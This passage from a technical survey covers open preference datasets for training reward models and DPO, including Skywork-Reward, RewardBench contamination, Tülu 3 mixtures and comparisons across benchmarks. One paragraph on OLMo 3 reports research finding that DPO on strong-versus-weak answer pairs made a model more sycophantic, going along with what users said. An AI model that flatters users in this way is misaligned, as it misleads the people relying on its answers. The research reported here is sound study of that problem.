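Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average of ArmoRM's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. They noticed that answers from the small Llama 3 8B often scored higher than those from the 70B models. They attributed this to a fault in ArmoRM and corrected for it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from every Air score and 0.05 from every Pro (Llama 3) score. For example, an Air pair with scores of 0.18 and 0.14 averages 0.16, but the correction lowers that to 0.06, below a Llama 3.1 70B pair that averages 0.10. They did not look for the best size of correction, though it clearly mattered, since only 42 of Air's 98,000 pairs were kept.

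After the correction, Skywork-Reward kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. As a result, half of the selected Magpie pairs are about mathematics and another 14% are about code.

Ranking by the average is slightly odd, because it measures the overall quality of the two answers, not the gap between them. A pair with scores of 0.16 and 0.15 ranks above one with 0.20 and 0.05, although ArmoRM's scores favor one answer much more clearly in the second pair. Liu and colleagues say that the rule worked in practice and kept pairs with a varied range of gaps, but they do not claim that it is the best rule.

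WildGuardMix covers safety. The chosen answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. An early version of Skywork's reward model already did well on the straightforward pairs, so Liu and colleagues dropped them and kept the adversarial ones, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful. Training on all of the adversarial pairs hurt the model's general performance more than it helped safety. They therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had ranked correctly, which improved safety with little loss elsewhere. This filter presumably removed some pairs that were only difficult, along with mislabelled ones.

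To test the collection, they trained the same starting model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, on three datasets and ran RewardBench.

| Training data for Gemma-2-27B | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Full pool of 378,000 pairs | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| Final 80,000 pairs | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

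Most of the improvement came from choosing different sources, which added 4.5 points. Filtering added another 1.2 points, but only 0.7 in a repeat of the test with Llama 3.1 8B. But discarding nearly four fifths of the pool did not lower the overall score, and training took much less compute.

The largest change was on Chat Hard. Its polished wrong answers resemble the rejected answers in OffsetBias, which read well but contain a specific error. Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and none scored above its 93.8.

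### The overlap with RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 prompts from Magpie Ultra seemed to overlap with the benchmark. A script searching for shared runs of words found 5,402 overlapping prompts in the whole collection. The overlap was surprising because a language model had written the Magpie prompts from scratch. The maintainers suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of the same prompts. RewardBench draws on sources that reuse prompts from popular training sets, and a model asked for a typical user question may well produce one it has memorised.

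Skywork removed the overlapping Magpie Ultra pairs and released the remaining 77,000 or so as version 0.2, which still had 445 flagged prompts. After retraining, the 27B model rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8B model from 92.5 to 93.1, even though removing contamination normally lowers scores. Removing all the remaining matches made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with those in RewardBench. They found nothing unusual in the prompts but left a close study of the chosen and rejected answers to future work, so this explanation is a guess. The rise is also only about half a point and may just be variation between training runs.

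A less surprising explanation is that the overlap gave the models little help on the benchmark. The script matched prompts, and training on a question with two Llama answers does not show a reward model the benchmark's answers or teach it which of them is right. Later tests fit this explanation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on seven benchmarks, and the clean-up raised the 27B model's average from 70.5 to 71.2 but lowered the 8B model's from 70.1 to 69.1.

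The same script that flagged prompts in Skywork's data also flagged 15,349 in Preference 700K, a dataset used to train many of the other models on the leaderboard.

### What a high RewardBench score was worth

After the release, Skywork's researchers filtered the collection further, to 66,000 pairs, and the 27B model's RewardBench score rose to 96.3. Adding 20,000 of the discarded Magpie pairs raised it to 96.8. They withheld these models, partly because they could not tell whether the data had improved or the models were just fitting RewardBench more closely.

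In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their results on newer tests. The scores were correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer tests could rise, fall or stay the same. The table below shows four examples. Its last column averages each model's scores on six newer tests, including RM-Bench, JudgeBench and a set of real users' choices from the website Chatbot Arena.

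| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 8B | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 63.5 |
| Skywork Gemma-2-27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 67.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |

ArmoRM scored almost 6 points higher on RewardBench than the model it was built from, but a point lower on the other tests. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which another developer made with a modified training method, matched Skywork's model on RewardBench but scored 7 points lower on the other tests. Its choices matched those of the Chatbot Arena users only 52.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

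The leaderboard was also less varied than it looked. Of the top 20 models, 16 were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or trained on very similar data. Liu and colleagues conclude that open preference data had hardly progressed since September 2024. The many Skywork derivatives near the top were weak evidence that the data was good, since each new entry partly repeated earlier results.

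In June 2025, AI2 replaced the benchmark with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The six categories are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on the question, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u") and ties.

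The ties category, the most unusual, contains prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might train a chatbot to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than a correct answer to an incorrect one.

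Scores fell by about 20 points on the new test. Skywork's original 27B model, which scored 93.8 on the old test, scored 75.8 on the new one and only 40.3 on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also found that the old and new scores matched less well for other developers' models than for those they had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign that developers had been tuning their models to the first RewardBench.

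RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness better for choosing among answers than for training a chatbot. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good chatbots, but some of the highest-scoring ones did badly. This happened when the reward model and the chatbot were trained from different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts were unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own chatbot instead of downloading the finished reward model.

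### SynPref-40M: more pairs, and better labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger pool of public data, SynPref-40M, which contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources. In a test on an early version of the pool, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data hardly improved the reward model.

Checking the labels made the difference. The work began with version 0.2 of the 80,000 pairs and went through eight rounds, which together produced about a million checked pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators verified a portion of the labels, using search engines for facts and language models to run code. A reward model trained on the other labels then tried to predict the human-verified ones, and its mistakes determined which pairs to look at next. If p is the probability that the model gave to the verified choice, the system fetched this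 many similar pairs from the pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

Eight similar pairs were added for each pair the model got wrong, four for each pair it got right with a confidence of 0.6, and one for each it got right with a confidence of 0.9. Several language models judged the new pairs after being given similar human-verified examples.

Liu and colleagues filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. They trained a second reward model on human-verified labels only, and kept a pair if its original label matched the preference of this model and also that of either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. This left 26 million pairs. Many of the 14 million rejected pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as chosen, so the team tried swapping their labels and putting them back.

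| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Skywork's 80,000 pairs, version 0.2 | 69.1 |
| 26 million checked pairs | 85.8 |
| The same, plus pairs with swapped labels | 88.6 |

The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In the test on the early pool, an 8B model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat it. In a sample of the swapped pairs, people agreed with the new label 92% of the time, which is strong evidence that a lot of public preference data has the preferred and rejected responses reversed.

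In smaller experiments on the first round, filtering with language models alone improved the average by 0.1 points, while filtering with human annotators improved it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidance for each pair and outside tools added 3.2. The annotators also prioritized pairs with a fairly objective answer, which probably suits benchmarks such as RM-Bench better than questions of taste.

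All of these scores come from benchmarks. In 2025, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* objected that Skywork had not used the new reward models to train a chatbot, so nobody could tell whether they were useful. A later version of Skywork's paper includes that experiment. It started from a Llama 3.1 8B model with SFT, which averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Reinforcement learning with the new 8B reward model raised the average to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's official chat version. With the older 8B reward model, which was trained on the 80,000 pairs and had scored 93.1 on RewardBench, the average fell to 31.6. The older model did better with another chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, raising its average from 40.0 to 45.9, but the new one raised it to 52.3.

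## Tülu 3's preference mixtures and side-by-side tests of the datasets, November 2024 onwards

Skywork cut its data down to 80,000 pairs, but AI2 generated several times that number for Tülu 3, a family of chatbots built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the data, the code and many failed experiments, so readers can see what the different parts of the data contributed.

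### Rebuilding UltraFeedback with newer models

AI2 kept UltraFeedback's basic method. The prompts included some already used in SFT, unused ones from the same collections, UltraFeedback's prompts without the TruthfulQA questions, and prompts to which AI2 added a constraint such as a word limit. For each prompt, AI2 drew four models at random from an updated pool and had each write an answer. For some prompts, one answer came from Tülu 3's SFT model. Researchers call answers from the model being trained on-policy and answers from other models off-policy.

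GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and AI2 paired the answer that had the highest average with a random lower-rated one. If the four answers averaged 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers could be 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 points.

AI2 made separate mixtures for its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

| Part | Pairs | 8B | 70B |
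|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, off-policy answers | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| SFT prompts, one on-policy answer | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| Prompts with an added constraint | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations), seen in SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts not seen in SFT | 82,783 | no | yes |
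| Persona IF (synthetic prompts with constraints) | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | | 271,409 | 334,302 |

Over a third of the 8B mixture is about following exact instructions. For Persona IF, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the easier prompt became the rejected answer to the original. For example, if the original prompt requires a summary in under 50 words and the rewrite allows 100, an 80-word summary satisfies only the rewrite.

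AI2 used its usual GPT-4o ratings to choose answers to the prompts with added constraints, and many of the chosen answers broke those constraints. When AI2 checked about 66,000 of these pairs with a program, only about 26,000 chosen answers passed. Adding only the verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by just 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average, so AI2 used the unverified pairs. A chosen answer that breaks a constraint can still be better than the rejected one, but these labels are poor evidence of whether an answer follows instructions.

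### Why AI2 used the pairs for DPO

Unlike Skywork's collection, these mixtures were mainly meant for DPO. To compare DPO with PPO, AI2 trained a reward model on one of its mixtures and used it for PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 14 times as much machine time, with about 28 hours on two nodes (multi-GPU servers) against about 4 hours on one for DPO. AI2 trained the reward model only once and did not tune it, so PPO might have done better with more work, but DPO let the team test many more mixtures.

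AI2 used a version of DPO that corrects for length. In ordinary DPO, the implicit reward adds up over all the tokens in the answer. The corrected version divides it by the number of tokens, |y|:

reward = (β / |y|) · log(π / π_ref)

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a 400-token chosen answer by 20 and that of a 100-token rejected answer by 5. Ordinary DPO computes a gap of 15β in favour of the chosen answer. Length-normalised DPO divides each increase by the answer's length, which gives 0.05 per token for both, so it computes no gap and keeps training on the pair.

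On the same UltraFeedback pairs, length-normalized DPO averaged between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, compared with 55.7 for the starting model.

### What made the pairs more useful

Scores rose as AI2 added pairs with new prompts, but adding more pairs from the same prompts did not help. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, by pairing its existing answers in more ways, left the average score about the same and slightly lowered the scores on mathematics and chat. Dong and colleagues had expanded UltraFeedback in the same way for Preference 700K, so Preference 700K may contain much less information than its size suggests.

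Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones. Including on-policy answers also worked better than using only other models' answers, though the pairs listed as on-policy make up just 7% of the 8B mixture.

The choice of judge made little difference. AI2 had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a chatbot on each set of labels. The chatbots' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 57.2. A developer who wanted to avoid OpenAI's models could therefore have used an open judge with almost no loss in quality.

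AI2 also took the prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, generated new answers and had GPT-4o label them. DPO worked better with the new pairs than with the originals, including HelpSteer2's human-rated ones. Because the new answers came from stronger models, this result does not show that GPT-4o is a better judge than NVIDIA's annotators.

Adding synthetic pairs for mathematics and code did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score. AI2's best mixtures beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 on the 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than itself.

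### Replacing the reward model with a checker

After DPO, AI2 trained Tülu 3 further with a method it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each of the model's answers. The reward is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. AI2 used PPO on about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 harder problems from the MATH dataset, and 14,973 prompts with constraints that a program can verify.

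RLVR raised the score on the matching test in each of the three areas, but it did not always raise the average across all tests. Adding a reward model's score to the checker's reward made the results worse. AI2 still used the reward model in a minor role, to initialise the part of PPO that estimates future reward.

The stages of the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, show how preference pairs and the checker affected different skills.

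| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the chat score by 19 points but lowered the MATH score, which RLVR then raised above its pre-DPO level. RLVR relies on a checker, which can't be used to score advice or poems, so AI2 still needed preference data for these.

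### OLMo 3 and deliberately weak answers

For OLMo 3, its 2025 family of models, AI2 changed how it made preference pairs. The idea came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposed that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is. In the main experiment, a 3B Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a weaker model wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs gave the Tülu 3 8B SFT model an average score 0.4 points higher than AI2's own preference mixture did. With chosen answers from a 3B Llama, the Tülu model's GSM8K score rose by 5.5 points, although that Llama was worse at GSM8K than the Tülu model.

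*Olmo 3* (2025) applies this to reasoning. Imitating some of the answers from strong models no longer helped, but pairing those answers with much worse ones made them useful again. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. These pairs need no judge because the developer assumes the larger model's answer is better. Another 125,000 pairs had labels from a GPT judge, and 10,000 were conversations with several turns.

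This method has drawbacks. The same paper found that after DPO, the 7B model was more than twice as likely to be sycophantic, meaning that it went along with what the user said. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training only on the Qwen pairs. When the same two models write every pair, a chatbot may also learn to copy one model's habits instead of learning what makes an answer good. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used a more varied set of models to make such shortcuts harder to learn.

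### The datasets compared for DPO

AI2 compared its mixtures with other datasets on tests it had used to develop the mixtures. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues made a more neutral comparison in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). They trained eight models on five open datasets with identical settings and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The table shows the average scores for two of the models.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
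|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO (44,000 pairs selected from open datasets) | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

Both models had been fine-tuned on AI2's SFT data, which might have favoured AI2's preference pairs. But Tülu 3 also came first among the five datasets on the other six models, which had different SFT data. HelpSteer2 made little difference, raising the average on six of the eight models, usually by about half a point, and slightly lowering it on two.

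Most of Tülu 3's advantage on Llama came from a few of the 14 benchmarks. IFEval rose from 72.5 to 80.4 with Tülu 3, compared with 73.9 with HelpSteer2, and MATH rose from 12.1 to 22.7, compared with 14.9. None of the benchmarks measures how helpful people find an open-ended answer, which is what HelpSteer2's annotators rated.

Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with a reward model. It gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs in Tülu 3, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The other 20 to 30% are not necessarily mislabelled, because the reward model, Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 8B, makes many mistakes and many pairs are close to ties. The model was also not fully independent, since it was trained partly on UltraFeedback's labels.

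The disagreements were still useful for filtering. Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen answer that scored fairly high and above the rejected one. These 170,000 pairs barely beat Tülu 3 on Llama (54.16) and did worse on code and following exact instructions. They then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 pairs on reasoning and factual questions with prompts of only average quality. The final mixture of 190,000 pairs, UltraMix, averaged 56.04 on Llama and 62.05 on Qwen, with 30% fewer pairs than Tülu 3. Its lead over Tülu 3 is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the additions after seeing which benchmark scores were weak and then reported results on the same benchmarks.

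A later comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences. It started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and used each dataset once for DPO and once to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points. The DPO average covers GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2.

| Original dataset | DPO: IFEval | DPO: average of four tests | Reward model: RewardBench 2 |
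|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +2.5 | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | +5.2 | +4.4 | +37.7 |
| Tülu 3, 8B mixture | +6.9 | +4.3 | +29.7 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | +4.9 | +4.1 | +37.8 |

Melikidze and colleagues repeated some training runs to measure random variation, and they treat differences below 0.8 points in the DPO average as noise. By that standard, the datasets are tied for DPO. Tülu 3 still leads on IFEval, as it did in the earlier comparison, which makes sense because much of the mixture is about exact instructions. Its advantage as a general-purpose DPO dataset is less certain and seems to depend on the tests and training settings.

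All of these differences are small compared with the effect of choosing better pairs. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 newer models answer each prompt, and a reward model predicted each answer's score and its uncertainty. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, then picked the two answers whose scores could plausibly be furthest apart. If answer A has a predicted score of 2.0 ± 0.5 and B has −1.0 ± 1.0, the largest plausible gap is 2.5 − (−2.0) = 4.5. A large Qwen model judged only the selected pair, and the reward model learned from the result before the next batch.

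On Tülu 3's prompts, DeltaUCB raised the DPO gain from 4.3 to 11.4 points. Most of the improvement was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge, but TruthfulQA scores also improved much more than with the original pairs.

### The datasets compared for reward models

Skywork's data leads the last column of the table above by 8 points on RewardBench 2, well beyond the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Its value for reward models seems to lie in its particular answers and labels, perhaps including the polished wrong answers from OffsetBias, and not in its prompts. With DeltaUCB's new answers to Skywork's prompts, the gain was only 26.2 points, compared with 37.7 for the original pairs. On Tülu 3's prompts, the new pairs did better than the originals (38.3 against 29.7).

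The broadest comparison is in the appendix of *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 open datasets, using the same method and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and averaged each model's results across seven benchmarks. The table shows the datasets most relevant here.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena users' choices | Average of seven |
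|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| Tülu 3, 8B mixture | 82.1 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 68.7 |
| Preference 700K | 85.6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3, 70B mixture | 80.2 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Magpie-Pro (Llama 3.1) | 87.7 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
| Magpie-Air | 87.8 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
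| HelpSteer | 78.8 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 61.7 |

The top 12 datasets averaged between 68.1 and 69.4, too close to rank with confidence. Seven of them were AI2 mixtures for Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, an earlier AI2 family. Pooling all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly below the best single dataset. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, did as well as almost all the later datasets.

The ranking also depends heavily on the test. Magpie's sets were among the best on the original RewardBench but about 5 points behind UltraFeedback on RewardBench 2. A collection of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena scored highest at predicting the choices of that site's users (69.4), but its overall average was only 61.7.

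Skywork's 80,000 pairs are not among the 39 datasets, but Skywork's own 8B reward model, trained on those pairs, averaged 69.1 on the same benchmarks. It scored 7 points higher than the UltraFeedback model on RewardBench 2, consistent with Melikidze and colleagues' finding, but 7 points lower on RM-Bench. The full versions of Skywork's source datasets did worse on their own: 63.6 for HelpSteer2, 63.0 for WildGuardMix, 57.9 for OffsetBias and 55.5 for Magpie Ultra. This suggests that a dataset covering one narrow skill can be useful in a mixture even if it does poorly alone.

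Preference data that works well for DPO can be less useful for training reward models. Melikidze and colleagues also tested OLMo 3's combination of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback's prompts. It gave the largest DPO gain of any method (13.7 points) but raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 10.0, compared with 27.8 for randomly chosen pairs, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the answers. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than their Qwen judge (83.9 against 74.4), but chatbots trained on pairs labelled with its scores were significantly worse.

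### Why HelpSteer2 fell behind

HelpSteer2 had beaten the older human-labelled datasets by almost 10 points in June 2024, but it came 24th of 39 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. A likely reason is its small size. HelpSteer3, which has about four times as many comparisons, scored 4.6 points higher, though it also added code, science and other languages. Using the same training settings for every dataset may have made the size problem worse. Liu and colleagues' development runs made one pass through the data in batches of 256 pairs, which gives only about 40 model updates for HelpSteer2, compared with about 1,300 for UltraFeedback's 340,000 pairs.

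But size cannot fully explain the scores. The first HelpSteer had about 37,000 pairs and scored lower than HelpSteer2, while Capybara, with fewer than 15,000, scored 65.7. In AI2's DPO experiment, new answers and labels for HelpSteer2's prompts gave better results than the originals. Djuhera and colleagues found that the reward model often gave the two answers in a HelpSteer2 pair nearly equal scores, which leaves DPO little to learn from. They had made the pairs from mean ratings, and if they averaged all five attributes, verbosity counted as much as correctness.

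The training loss probably mattered less. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores the ratings and the strength of each preference, but using them added only about 2 points on RewardBench in NVIDIA's experiments.

The base model may matter more. NVIDIA's 70B reward model from October 2024, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and comparisons, averaged 71.6 on the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, slightly above Skywork's 27B model. Liu and colleagues' own HelpSteer2 model, which presumably had at most 8 billion parameters like the rest of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 63.6. A larger model starts with more information about what makes an answer correct, so it may need fewer examples to learn to score one. The 8-point gap also reflects NVIDIA's loss function and additional labels, so it is an upper estimate of the larger model's contribution.
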